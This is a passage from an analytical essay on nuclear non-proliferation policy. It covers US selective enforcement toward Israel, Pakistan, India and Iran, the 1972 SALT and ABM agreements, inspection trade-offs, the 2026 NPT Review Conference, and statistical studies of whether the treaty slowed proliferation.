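Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller used declassified documents to study American policy towards these three states. They reject the view that Washington simply gave up non-proliferation for an alliance or domestic politics. When it could not prevent a weapons programme, it pressed the government not to test, declare or transfer its weapons. They argue that it wanted to protect the non-proliferation regime's credibility and keep other states from following. Brands considers this a partial success. American pressure helped to keep South Africa's arsenal hidden until the government gave it up, and may have kept nuclear weapons from playing a more open role in the Middle East.

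Julia Macdonald replies that valuable partners still received milder treatment. She asks whether Washington would have gone further if these states had mattered less, for instance by refusing to sell Israel F-4 fighter jets until it signed the NPT. Brands suspects that Rabinowitz and Miller overstate how firmly Washington opposed Pakistan's programme. Leopoldo Nuti goes further than both and concludes that, "when push came to shove", Cold War strategy came first in both the White House and the Kremlin.

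The dates of the aid to Pakistan support the critics. Pakistan's programme was more advanced in 1981 than in 1979, so a government responding only to the danger would have increased the pressure. Instead, Washington resumed aid, then withdrew it when it no longer needed Pakistan's help in the Afghan war. Rabinowitz and Miller are still right that the United States was not indifferent when it made an exception. It kept asking for restraint but stopped making its aid conditional on it.

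### The exception for India

India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which sets common rules for nuclear exports. In 1992 its members agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless that state accepted IAEA inspection of all its nuclear facilities. India refused because it would have had to open its weapons plants to inspectors. When it tested again in 1998, the United States and several other governments imposed sanctions.

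George W. Bush reversed this policy in July 2005, when he agreed with Prime Minister Manmohan Singh to seek full civil nuclear trade with India. Congress changed American law the following year. India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, place 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, and continue its voluntary pause in testing. It did not have to reduce its arsenal or stop producing bomb material. In September 2008 the NSG, which decides by consensus, exempted India from its rule. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and other members had held out for stricter conditions but gave way under strong American pressure.

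Supporters of the deal argued that India would never disarm alone, and that inspecting 14 reactors was better than continuing to punish a democracy with a good record on exports. Critics answered that imported fuel would free India's scarce uranium for weapons. They also objected that India had kept its bomb and still obtained the civil nuclear trade that other states receive under Article IV in return for renouncing nuclear weapons. Many American officials openly hoped that a stronger India would balance China. Pakistan asked for a similar deal and Washington refused, citing among other things the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. China then sold Pakistan more reactors without seeking an exemption.

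In the roundtable on *Stopping the Bomb*, the historian Jayita Sarkar asks whether American fears had a "North-South dimension". The Chinese and Indian tests alarmed Washington in a way that the British and French tests and Israel's capability did not. A North-South divide fits the American reaction to India's 1974 test better than it fits the 2005 US-India nuclear deal. In 2005 India still had its bombs and still rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United States now wanted it as a partner.

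### Which violations are punished, and which stay secret

A few famous cases can mislead, so Jeffrey Kaplow tested for selective punishment statistically in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*. He examined pairs of states from 1957 to 2001 in which one had a nuclear weapons programme or arsenal and the other might punish it. He recorded whether the second state threatened or imposed sanctions on strategic goods, and whether it considered attacking nuclear facilities. Both were rare. Sanctions, or threats of them, occurred in only about 0.6 per cent of roughly 30,000 observations, each covering one pair in one year.

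Politically close states, as measured by their UN votes, were less likely to sanction one another or consider attacking one another. An alliance with a nuclear-armed state clearly reduced the risk of sanctions in only one of Kaplow's four models. Violators that had joined more of the other non-proliferation agreements open to them also faced fewer sanctions. Among the pairs of states at greatest risk, raising the violator's score for supporting such agreements from one standard deviation below average to one above lowered the chance of sanctions by about nine percentage points.

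NPT membership had the opposite effect. The coefficients in Kaplow's four models imply that the odds of sanctions were between four and eight times as high for an NPT member as for a non-member, other things being equal. A government that promises not to build the bomb and then tries to is apparently more likely to be sanctioned than one that never promised. Kaplow's data cover every potential enforcer, not just the United States. They cannot show why any particular government acted, but they are evidence against the idea that enforcement depends on friendship alone.

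Enforcement also depends on whether anyone reveals the violation. Exposure helps when the resulting pressure is likely to end the programme, but it may do harm when the programme will continue anyway, because neighbours may arm in self-defence and more distant states may conclude that violations are common. An enforcer that wants to protect the regime therefore has a reason to hide violations it cannot reverse and others would copy.

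Suppose that a country gains 1 from having the bomb, gains another 4 if its neighbour is armed, and loses 3 by breaking the rules. If it knows that its neighbour is armed, it gains 5 and loses 3 by building a bomb, so it builds. If it thinks there is only a 25 per cent chance that its neighbour is armed, it expects to gain 1 + (0.25 × 4) = 2, which is less than 3, so it abstains. It would build if it put the chance above 50 per cent. Keeping a first bomb secret can therefore prevent a second, but only while other governments think that a secret bomb is unlikely. If an enforcer is known for hiding violations, they will be less reassured when it reports none.

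American practice largely fits this pattern. Washington played down or withheld what it knew about the nuclear programmes of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. It judged these programmes hard to stop and likely to provoke other states. It publicised the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes, which it expected to be able to stop. It also publicised Brazil's programme, even though it expected Brazil to defy any pressure, because only Argentina seemed likely to respond and the two countries were already talking. In 1975 the CIA argued for delaying the open emergence of new nuclear powers, since other states would react less if they only suspected that a country had nuclear weapons than if they were certain.

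Favouritism could explain some of the same choices. Exposing Israel or Pakistan would have damaged a partnership and might have triggered sanctions under American law. India and Iraq were not allies, which counts against that explanation, but the United States helped Iraq in its war with Iran for much of the 1980s. The internal documents are stronger evidence against favouritism than the list of countries, because officials wrote to one another about keeping other states from following, and they were not trying to persuade the public.

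### Iran

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed an undeclared Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz, and the Security Council later imposed sanctions. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, Germany and the European Union to limit its enrichment and accept closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, compared with the roughly 90 per cent normally used in weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it.

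Donald Trump took the United States out of the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018. Inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits, but Trump objected that the limits would expire and did not cover missiles or support for armed groups. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then exceeded them in stages and began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, chiefly because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

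The larger war began on 28 February 2026. Nine days earlier, Iran had complained to the UN that a social media post by Trump contained "an explicit public threat of the use of force", The National (2026) reported. The first American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. That article and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) both say the 2026 strikes also hit nuclear facilities. But Cyprus Mail's *West presses Iran to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025, so the extent of the damage in 2026 is unclear.

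#### The case for and against the attacks

Washington's case rests on Iran's record and on self-defence. Iran concealed facilities, enriched uranium far beyond the needs of its power station, and has not accounted for the enriched material. The US Mission to the United Nations (2025) told the Security Council that the June strikes were collective self-defence against the threat to Israel. In its letter on the 2026 war, the mission again claimed self-defence and called the attacks "necessary and proportionate", as quoted in McBrien's *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC* (2026). In April the State Department said the campaign was only the latest round of a continuing armed conflict, in a statement reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026).

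Iran's ambassador to the UN, Amir Saeid Iravani, told the Security Council that the attacks "do not meet any of the criteria for self-defense", according to L'Orient Today. He denied that a state may attack to prevent a future threat. Some American critics agree with him on the law. An analysis in Just Security, a legal journal, argues that Washington has not shown that Iran carried out an armed attack on Israel or the United States, and that claiming a continuing conflict does not make up for this. The missiles that Iran fired at Israel in 2024, which Washington could cite, are weak support for a new war because that exchange of fire had ended long before.

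Both sides' accusations can be valid. Iran's failure to explain undeclared uranium is a breach whether or not the attacks were lawful. That breach does not entitle another state to bomb Iran, and the Security Council authorised neither campaign. The breach also did not prove that Iran was building a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in June 2025 that his inspectors had no evidence of a systematic effort to build one.

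#### Inspections and talks at the end of 2026

Weekly checks on Iran's enriched uranium ended with the strikes of June 2025, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had lost track of the stock months before the war of 2026. Its last estimate, for 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). By the agency's usual measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In the quarter before the Board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

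At that meeting the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspections. Iran had argued in a statement to member states the day before that nobody could guarantee its attackers would not use the inspectors' findings for further strikes, Cyprus Mail reports. This fear is reasonable for a country under open threat, but it also gives Iran a convenient reason to hide the uranium. Grossi maintains that access is a legal obligation. He has proposed restoring it in technical steps, while Tehran insists on a wider political settlement first, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*.

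The prospects for such a settlement are poor. The United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June, but the memorandum soon collapsed in a dispute over shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). The United States is now blockading Iranian ports, and Qatar and Pakistan are trying to restart negotiations. In early December, UN secretary-general António Guterres suggested that Iran might keep limited enrichment in exchange for free navigation through the strait. Trump said he was no longer seeking a deal, according to BOL News' *UN chief says US attack on Iran was a miscalculation*. TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports that Iranian legislators have prepared bills to leave the NPT and say they will pass one quickly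 if the leadership decides to withdraw.

#### A treaty member and the states outside

Iran accuses the IAEA of a double standard for demanding access to Iranian sites while Israel keeps an arsenal that nobody inspects. Grossi replies, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, that Israel is not a party to the NPT, and that he would be applying a double standard only if Israel had joined and he treated it differently. That is a good defence of the agency, which can hold a state only to what the state has accepted. It is also consistent with Kaplow's finding that NPT members face more punishment than outsiders.

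Grossi's answer does not explain U.S. choices. Washington tolerated Israel's secret arsenal, gave Pakistan money while it built its own, and opened nuclear trade to India. It attacked Iran, which had no bomb. Iran had to accept inspections because it belonged to the treaty, but no article of the treaty provides for an attack on a violator. Hostility between the U.S. and Iranian governments explains more of the difference, and so does deterrence, since bombing a nuclear-armed state is far more dangerous.

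American policy on such attacks has changed. In June 1981 Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq, an NPT member whose nuclear sites were under IAEA inspection. The United States voted with the rest of the Security Council for a resolution that condemned the attack and called on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under safeguards. In 2025 American aircraft joined Israel's in bombing nuclear sites in Iran, which was also an NPT member.

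## Did the nuclear powers limit themselves?

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). They were the first agreements to limit the superpowers' own long-range nuclear forces. The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles and had no end date.

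Self-limitation is a good test of motive only if the limits cover weapons that a superpower wanted.

### What the 1972 agreements left free

| Category | Limit |
|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | No new ones, which left the United States with 1,054 and the Soviet Union with about 1,600 |
| Missile launchers on submarines | At most 710 American and 950 Soviet, with older launchers scrapped to make room |
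| Missile defences | Two sites per country with 100 interceptors each, cut to one site in 1974 |
| Warheads on each missile | None |
| Accuracy of missiles | None |
| Long-range bombers | None |

The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 50 percent more land-based missiles than the United States. Washington accepted this partly because it had more bombers and had begun to fit its missiles with MIRVs, sets of warheads that separate in flight and strike different targets. The Soviet Union did not deploy MIRVs until the mid-1970s. Because the agreement limited only launchers, each side could add warheads without breaking it. The American stock of long-range warheads roughly doubled over the decade, and the Soviet stock grew faster.

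### Stability or advantage?

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin made the classic case for such agreements in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). McDonnell quotes their definition of arms control as any military cooperation between possible enemies that makes war less likely, limits its violence, or lowers the cost of preparing for it. An agreement can therefore succeed without removing any weapons. Schelling and Halperin saw the main danger as a crisis in which each side thought it would do better by striking first.

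Missile defence can give both sides a reason to strike first in a crisis. Suppose each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles and enough interceptors to stop 150. The interceptors are almost useless against a full attack, because 850 warheads get through. But a side that strikes first and destroys 850 enemy missiles faces only 150 in return, and its interceptors can stop them all. Without interceptors, those 150 warheads would hit the attacker's cities, and neither government would gain by going first. On this reading, the ABM Treaty made both countries safer because it limited their defences and so kept each vulnerable to retaliation.

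John Maurer, in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), finds a different purpose for the arms talks in the Nixon administration's records. The Soviet Union was building missiles faster than Congress would let the United States build them, but the Americans led in accuracy, MIRVs and submarines. Maurer argues that Nixon and Kissinger used the talks to cap the number of missiles and move the competition towards quality. Brendan Green makes a related argument in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020). He argues that American leaders doubted mutual destruction would stay assured, so they kept looking for ways to threaten Soviet forces and favoured limits that left them free to do so.

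Limiting missile defence served both common security and the interests of each power. At a summit in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had defended such systems as a way to save lives, and the Soviet Union was already building one around Moscow. It later became more interested in a ban, as it faced a race against American radars and computers. Nixon also had a reason to bargain. His missile defence programme had survived in the Senate in August 1969 only through the vice-president's casting vote, and he could not count on Congress to pay for more. The limit let each government leave a race it feared losing, and it also removed a reason to strike first.

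The deployment of MIRVs is harder to explain by a concern for stability alone. American officials had justified MIRVs as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences. The ABM Treaty kept those defences very small, yet the United States kept deploying them. MIRVs also make a first strike more tempting, because one missile carrying several warheads can destroy several missiles in their silos. A government that cared only about stability would have tried hard to ban them.

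On the competitive reading, Nixon and Kissinger sought to steer the rivalry towards American strengths. That interpretation explains their aims better than the results. The American advantage in land-based missiles lasted only a few years. The Soviet Union put MIRVs on its own larger missiles, and by the late 1970s American planners feared that these could destroy their silos. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences of a world with MIRVs more carefully.

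The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, saying that it needed defences against smaller states such as North Korea. It now plans a much larger system, Golden Dome. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's latest yearbook, gives an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. By Schelling and Halperin's logic, Russia and China would respond by adding missiles, whatever the system's purpose.

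### Why inspection makes agreements rare

Rivals seldom agree to arm less, even though doing so could often save them money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who also built the model of superpower collusion, argue that this is because an agreement needs enough inspection to prove that each side is complying, but the same inspection may show an enemy where to strike.

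If a state agrees to keep no more than 200 mobile missiles, an inspector who counts them also learns where they are and how their crews hide them. If a rival could use that knowledge to destroy the missiles, the state is safer in an open arms race. Agreement is possible only where some level of inspection reveals enough to catch a cheat but too little to help an attacker, and often no such level exists. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off among the great powers between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991. Iraq's fear of inspections had some basis, since American intelligence used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on the units that guarded Saddam Hussein.

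The earlier failure of Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal fits the theory well. In July 1955 he proposed that each superpower be allowed to fly over the other's territory to check that it was not preparing for war. As McDonnell recounts, Moscow rejected the idea two weeks later. The Americans would have learned far more from the flights than the Soviets would, because the Soviet Union was a closed country and the United States was an open one. Some of the sites photographed would also have been targets.

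By 1972 both sides could count each other's silos and submarines by satellite, without permission. SALT I relied on these satellites, so it exposed little that the other side could not already see. But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. In 1970 the Americans had proposed a ban on MIRVs, which are multiple warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target, to be verified by on-site inspection. The Soviets refused inspection and suggested a ban on production that would still allow tests. The American ban would have stopped Soviet engineers before they had tested a MIRV, while the Soviet one would have let them catch up. Fear of inspection and the pursuit of advantage both worked against a MIRV ban, and we cannot tell from this episode how much each mattered.

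The trade-off can ease when a treaty bans a whole class of weapon. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the superpowers eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let inspectors watch. After the deadline any such missile was a violation, so inspectors did not need to keep track of a permitted force. The treaty also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev's willingness to open sites that earlier Soviet leaders had kept closed.

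McDonnell advises American negotiators to seek inspections that detect cheating in time without being used to gather intelligence. He also finds that nuclear cooperation between great powers lasts longer when neither expects it to shift the balance between them. Both conditions are hard to meet with China. It has a much smaller arsenal than the United States, so revealing where its weapons are would put a larger share of them at risk. China may therefore have a sound security reason for its secrecy, even if secrecy is also convenient.

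### From 70,000 warheads to 12,000

The world's nuclear stockpile peaked in the mid-1980s at more than 70,000 warheads, according to L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimated roughly 40,000 in 1995, though the Russian share was uncertain. SIPRI's yearbook (2026) estimates 12,187 for January 2026, more than four-fifths below the peak.

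The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, made nearly all the cuts, and they made them after the Cold War ended. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed START I, which reduced long-range forces, and then each withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty. In 1995 the non-nuclear-weapon states accepted a permanent NPT and lost their main leverage. Almost half of the fall in stockpiles from their peak came after that, although some of it came from dismantling weapons that the military had already retired. The powers therefore probably did not cut their arsenals mainly to keep other members in the treaty. The cuts owed more to better relations and to stocks far larger than any war plan needed.

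The cuts also left the two largest powers far ahead of the others. The United States keeps 3,700 warheads available for military use and Russia 4,400, compared with 620 for China, 290 for France and 225 for Britain. SIPRI calculates that even if China passes 1,000 by 2030, it will have only about a quarter of either superpower's current stockpile. Self-limitation that preserves such a lead fits the cartel account. But nobody can steal a dismantled warhead or fire it by mistake, so the cuts improved safety even though they preserved the lead.

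The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but according to SIPRI, this is only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. SIPRI expects new weapons to outpace dismantling soon. The number of warheads deployed with operational forces has already risen, from 3,912 to 4,012 in a year (The Korea Herald, *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*, 2026). China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. Britain has raised the ceiling on its warhead stockpile, and in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in French warheads and said that France would stop publishing the size of its arsenal.

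The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, New START, expired in February 2026. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, plus 100 launchers in reserve. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* reports that Moscow offered to stay within these numbers as long as Washington did. The offer does not restore the treaty's inspections, which stopped in 2020, or its data exchanges, which Russia suspended in 2023.

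Both governments' proposals since then fit the competitive reading. Russia would prolong limits that never covered its large stock of short-range weapons. The United States wants talks among all five recognised nuclear powers, including China. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that China's disarmament director, Sun Xiaobo, told the conference that the American proposal was an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its responsibilities onto others. Russia has slightly more warheads than the United States, but Sun is right about the gap between them and China.

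### What Article VI has come to mean

In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave the disarmament article a stronger reading than its drafters had. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided that it would generally be unlawful. The majority could not say whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges agreed unanimously, however, that states must both pursue in good faith and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament.

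The opinion was advisory, and the court has never applied it to a particular government. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, brought cases in 2014 against the nuclear-armed states. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan reached the judges, who dismissed all three in 2016, ruling that no legal dispute had existed when the islands sued.

Governments that had lost patience with Article VI wrote a treaty of their own. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. Its parties may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or host another country's. A nuclear-armed state can join if it agrees to destroy its arsenal by a fixed deadline under verification. The ban took effect in 2021, and more than 70 states have joined, but no nuclear-armed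 state or NATO member has, so it removes no weapons directly. Its supporters hope to stigmatise nuclear weapons as earlier treaties stigmatised landmines, while its critics say it provides no way to deal with a state that cheats.

### The review conference of May 2026

The five recognised powers went further at earlier conferences than they did in 2026. In 2000 they gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, a phrase repeated in draft language published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The conferences last agreed on a substantive document in 2010. In 2015 the United States blocked the text over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to wording about Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which it had occupied.

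In 2026 the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a 13-page draft early and cut it to eight pages over four weeks. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the versions. Among the passages removed or weakened were:

- the urgency of disarmament, and criticism of states that expand or modernise their arsenals;
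- calls for a successor to New START and for a halt to the production of bomb material;
- no first use, and binding promises not to attack states without the bomb;
- the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely;
- concern about new nuclear-sharing arrangements;
- human control over nuclear weapons.

The principle about indefinite possession bears most directly on the treaty's purpose. Indonesia had warned that a permanent treaty would divide states for good, and thirty-one years later the conference could not keep a sentence denying this.

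Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised powers, while accusing one another in public, "worked together to methodically eliminate" specific commitments on disarmament. This is better evidence of a cartel of all five than anything in the negotiations of the 1960s, but the account does not say which government wanted which deletion. China has long pledged never to use nuclear weapons first and had no obvious reason to want the passage on first use removed. The five also did not get everything they wanted. The United States tried to remove support for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a 1996 agreement that has never taken effect, but most other members kept it in.

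The last draft weakened even the proposed duty of nuclear-weapon states to report on their progress. Earlier drafts would have had them present reports in open discussion in every five-year cycle. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes how the last draft limited this to the next cycle and moved it to a "private plenary", which probably meant excluding civil society.

A dispute over Iran finally prevented agreement. The last draft said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet did not put the text to a decision, so neither the United States nor Iran had to block it openly.

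The cuts had already left few governments eager to save the document, though the American delegate said afterwards that Iran had held the other members hostage. Elbahtimy found that many of the treaty's traditional supporters were indifferent to the document, and thinks other unresolved disputes could also have blocked it. In a statement on behalf of six countries, including Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, Ireland complained that the nuclear-weapon states had shown too little flexibility.

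### Have the institutions come to defend the existing order?

*The Nonproliferation Complex* argues that a network of agencies, research institutes and advocacy groups, funded largely by Western governments and foundations, faced a choice soon after 1968. The network could insist that the nuclear powers disarm and lose its influence, or concentrate on keeping the bomb from new states. It chose to concentrate on new states, and in 1995 it supported making the NPT permanent without firm disarmament terms. The paper quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who concluded that the NPT had become "a simple demand to the nuclear weapons have-nots to remain so".

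The essay's best example is Barack Obama, who called for a world without nuclear weapons in Prague in 2009, then accepted an $85 billion modernisation of the American arsenal. Leading advocates of non-proliferation applauded because the money helped to win approval for New START, a modest arms agreement with Russia. The essay's argument from funding is weaker, because people who sincerely thought only small steps were possible would have taken the same positions. New START, which the advocates defended in 2010, also did limit deployed weapons for fifteen years.

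The essay also claims that none of the treaty's nuclear-armed members has moved "even nominally" towards disarmament. That is hard to defend given the fall in warhead numbers, unless disarmament means only eliminating every warhead. Defenders of the nuclear powers can also argue, as the essay itself does at length, that no state could safely give up all its warheads without an assurance its rivals cannot give. A government can hide a few missiles, and a few are enough to destroy a country's main cities. The essay concludes that only a world state could verify and enforce complete disarmament.

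That reply is strong when arsenals are close to zero but weak at their present size. If two rivals each have 1,500 deployed warheads and one secretly keeps 50 more, the balance barely changes. If both have promised to have none, the one with 50 can dictate terms. The lack of assurance therefore explains why the United States and Russia have not abolished their arsenals, but not why they let New START lapse without a successor, or why the United States and China have never ratified the test-ban treaty, which has a worldwide network of monitoring stations. According to United Nations minutes of a 2024 preparatory meeting, one delegation insisted that disarmament must not depend on the security environment. That is too much to expect of rivals who fear each other, but Article VI requires them to negotiate, and they are not doing so.

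Joseph Nye's condition is that the nuclear powers rely less on nuclear weapons, which they could do without giving them all up. For about two decades after the Cold War, the United States and Russia could claim to be meeting this condition. SIPRI now finds that governments are relying more on nuclear weapons.

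## Did the treaty slow the spread, and did that reduce war?

In March 1963 John F. Kennedy warned at a press conference that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine states have nuclear weapons. Supporters of the NPT often credit the treaty with the difference.

### The forecasts and the outcome

Kennedy drew on a secret study that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. Carl Robichaud, who helps run a grant programme on nuclear weapons, recounts in Asterisk that McNamara named eight states that might acquire the bomb by 1973 and thought many more could follow as it became cheaper. Four of the eight eventually built one.

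| Country on McNamara's list | Did it build the bomb? | When did it join the NPT? | Formal American ally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, in 1964 | 1992 | No |
| Israel | Yes, in the late 1960s | Never | No |
| India | Yes, first test in 1974 | Never | No |
| South Africa | Yes, around 1980, and later gave it up | 1991 | No |
| Sweden | No | 1970 | No |
| Australia | No | 1973 | Yes |
| West Germany | No | 1975 | Yes |
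| Japan | No | 1976 | Yes |

Of the eight countries compared, four built the bomb, all outside the treaty, and the four that joined in the 1970s never built one. But three of the four that joined also had an American promise of defence (Sweden had no formal ally), and all four were prosperous democracies that traded heavily with the West. Eight cases are too few to separate the treaty's effect from these other influences.

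The forecasts are also a poor baseline. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came within months of that estimate. Later forecasters overestimated the spread. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make atomic weapons had resisted the temptation, but Canada, which had taken part in the wartime bomb project and ran its own reactors, had already chosen not to build them. After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to build the bomb. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired it since.

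*Durable institution under fire?*, an article on the treaty's prospects in a world of several great powers, says that more than 30 states have explored acquiring nuclear weapons. It contrasts the nine states that have them today with the dozens that would if every capable state had pursued them. The difference is an upper limit on the treaty's effect, because many capable states would have stopped even without a treaty. Robichaud thinks most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against the bomb.

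### Why members would abstain more in any case

Governments choose whether to join the NPT, and those that never wanted the bomb have the least reason to stay out. This makes the treaty's effect hard to measure, as *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains. Some governments join to gain civil nuclear technology and avoid criticism, and the treaty does not change their plans. Others want the bomb but join under pressure from allies, and inspections and the threat of punishment then hold them back. New leaders may also regret that their country joined but stay for fear that leaving would reveal their intentions. Every member has a reason to say that it never wanted the bomb, so outsiders cannot easily tell which ones the treaty restrains.

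In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 80 join the treaty and 20 stay out. Two members (2.5 per cent) and eight outsiders (40 per cent) start weapons programmes. Two very different scenarios could produce these figures, so they do not by themselves show that the treaty worked. In both scenarios, half of the states that want the bomb start a programme unless the treaty stops them.

| | Treaty has no effect | Treaty has a large effect |
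|---|---|---|
| Members that want the bomb | 4 | 24 |
| Members that would start a programme without the treaty | 2 | 12 |
| Members that do start one | 2 | 2 |
| Outsiders that want the bomb | 16 | 16 |
| Outsiders that start a programme | 8 | 8 |
| Programmes that the treaty prevents | 0 | 10 |

A researcher who knew which states wanted the bomb could compare treaty members with non-members among those states alone. If the treaty has no effect, half of each group starts a programme. If it has a large effect, only 2 of the 24 members that want the bomb start one, or about 8 per cent, compared with half of the non-members. In practice, researchers have to guess which governments want the bomb, and those that do usually hide it.

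### What the statistical studies found

Statistical studies long disagreed about whether the treaty slowed proliferation. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu surveyed 13 of them. Six linked the treaty with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007) found that members were less likely to start weapons programmes, but that the treaty had not deterred proliferation across the international system as a whole. Classifying a handful of cases differently can change a study's conclusion, because few states have built the bomb and the dates of secret programmes are uncertain.

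In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu then tried to correct for the fact that countries choose whether to join. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify in each year, matched members with non-members whose estimated likelihoods were very similar, and compared how often each group sought nuclear weapons. According to CSIS, they estimated that a country's chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

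That nearly sixfold difference is only as reliable as the matching. If the matching leaves out a sign that a government wants the bomb, that desire could explain both why the government stayed out of the treaty and why it started a weapons programme. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a missing factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. A smaller one could still reduce the estimated effect, so the effect's direction is more certain than its size.

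Comparing members with non-members could also understate the treaty's effect, because the treaty may restrain non-members too. A non-member whose neighbours have all joined has less to fear, and so less reason to arm. Coe and Vaynman's inference that the regime substantially reduced proliferation depends on enforcement against both groups, which the comparison would also partly miss.

In *Signing Away the Bomb*, Kaplow (2022) uses declassified documents and new data on membership and weapons programmes to argue that the treaty slowed proliferation, partly by giving governments information about one another. He also finds that it encouraged nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb quickly without having done so. Robichaud estimates that two dozen countries keep some latency as a hedge. A count of nuclear-armed states doesn't show how close these countries are to having a bomb.

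Another argument for the treaty is that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to it and to its safeguards, as CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out. North Korea left before its first test. But inspectors learned in the 1990s that North Korea and Romania had secretly extracted plutonium, and that inspections had missed a weapons programme in Iraq, also a member. That programme came to light only because Iraq was defeated in the Gulf War of 1991. Without the war, Iraq might well have produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

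### Sanctions, alliances and the treaty's share

American pressure is the best-documented rival explanation. According to Nicholas Miller of Brown University, nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. Miller attributes the decline largely to American laws of the mid-1970s that threatened to cut off economic and military support to states seeking the bomb.

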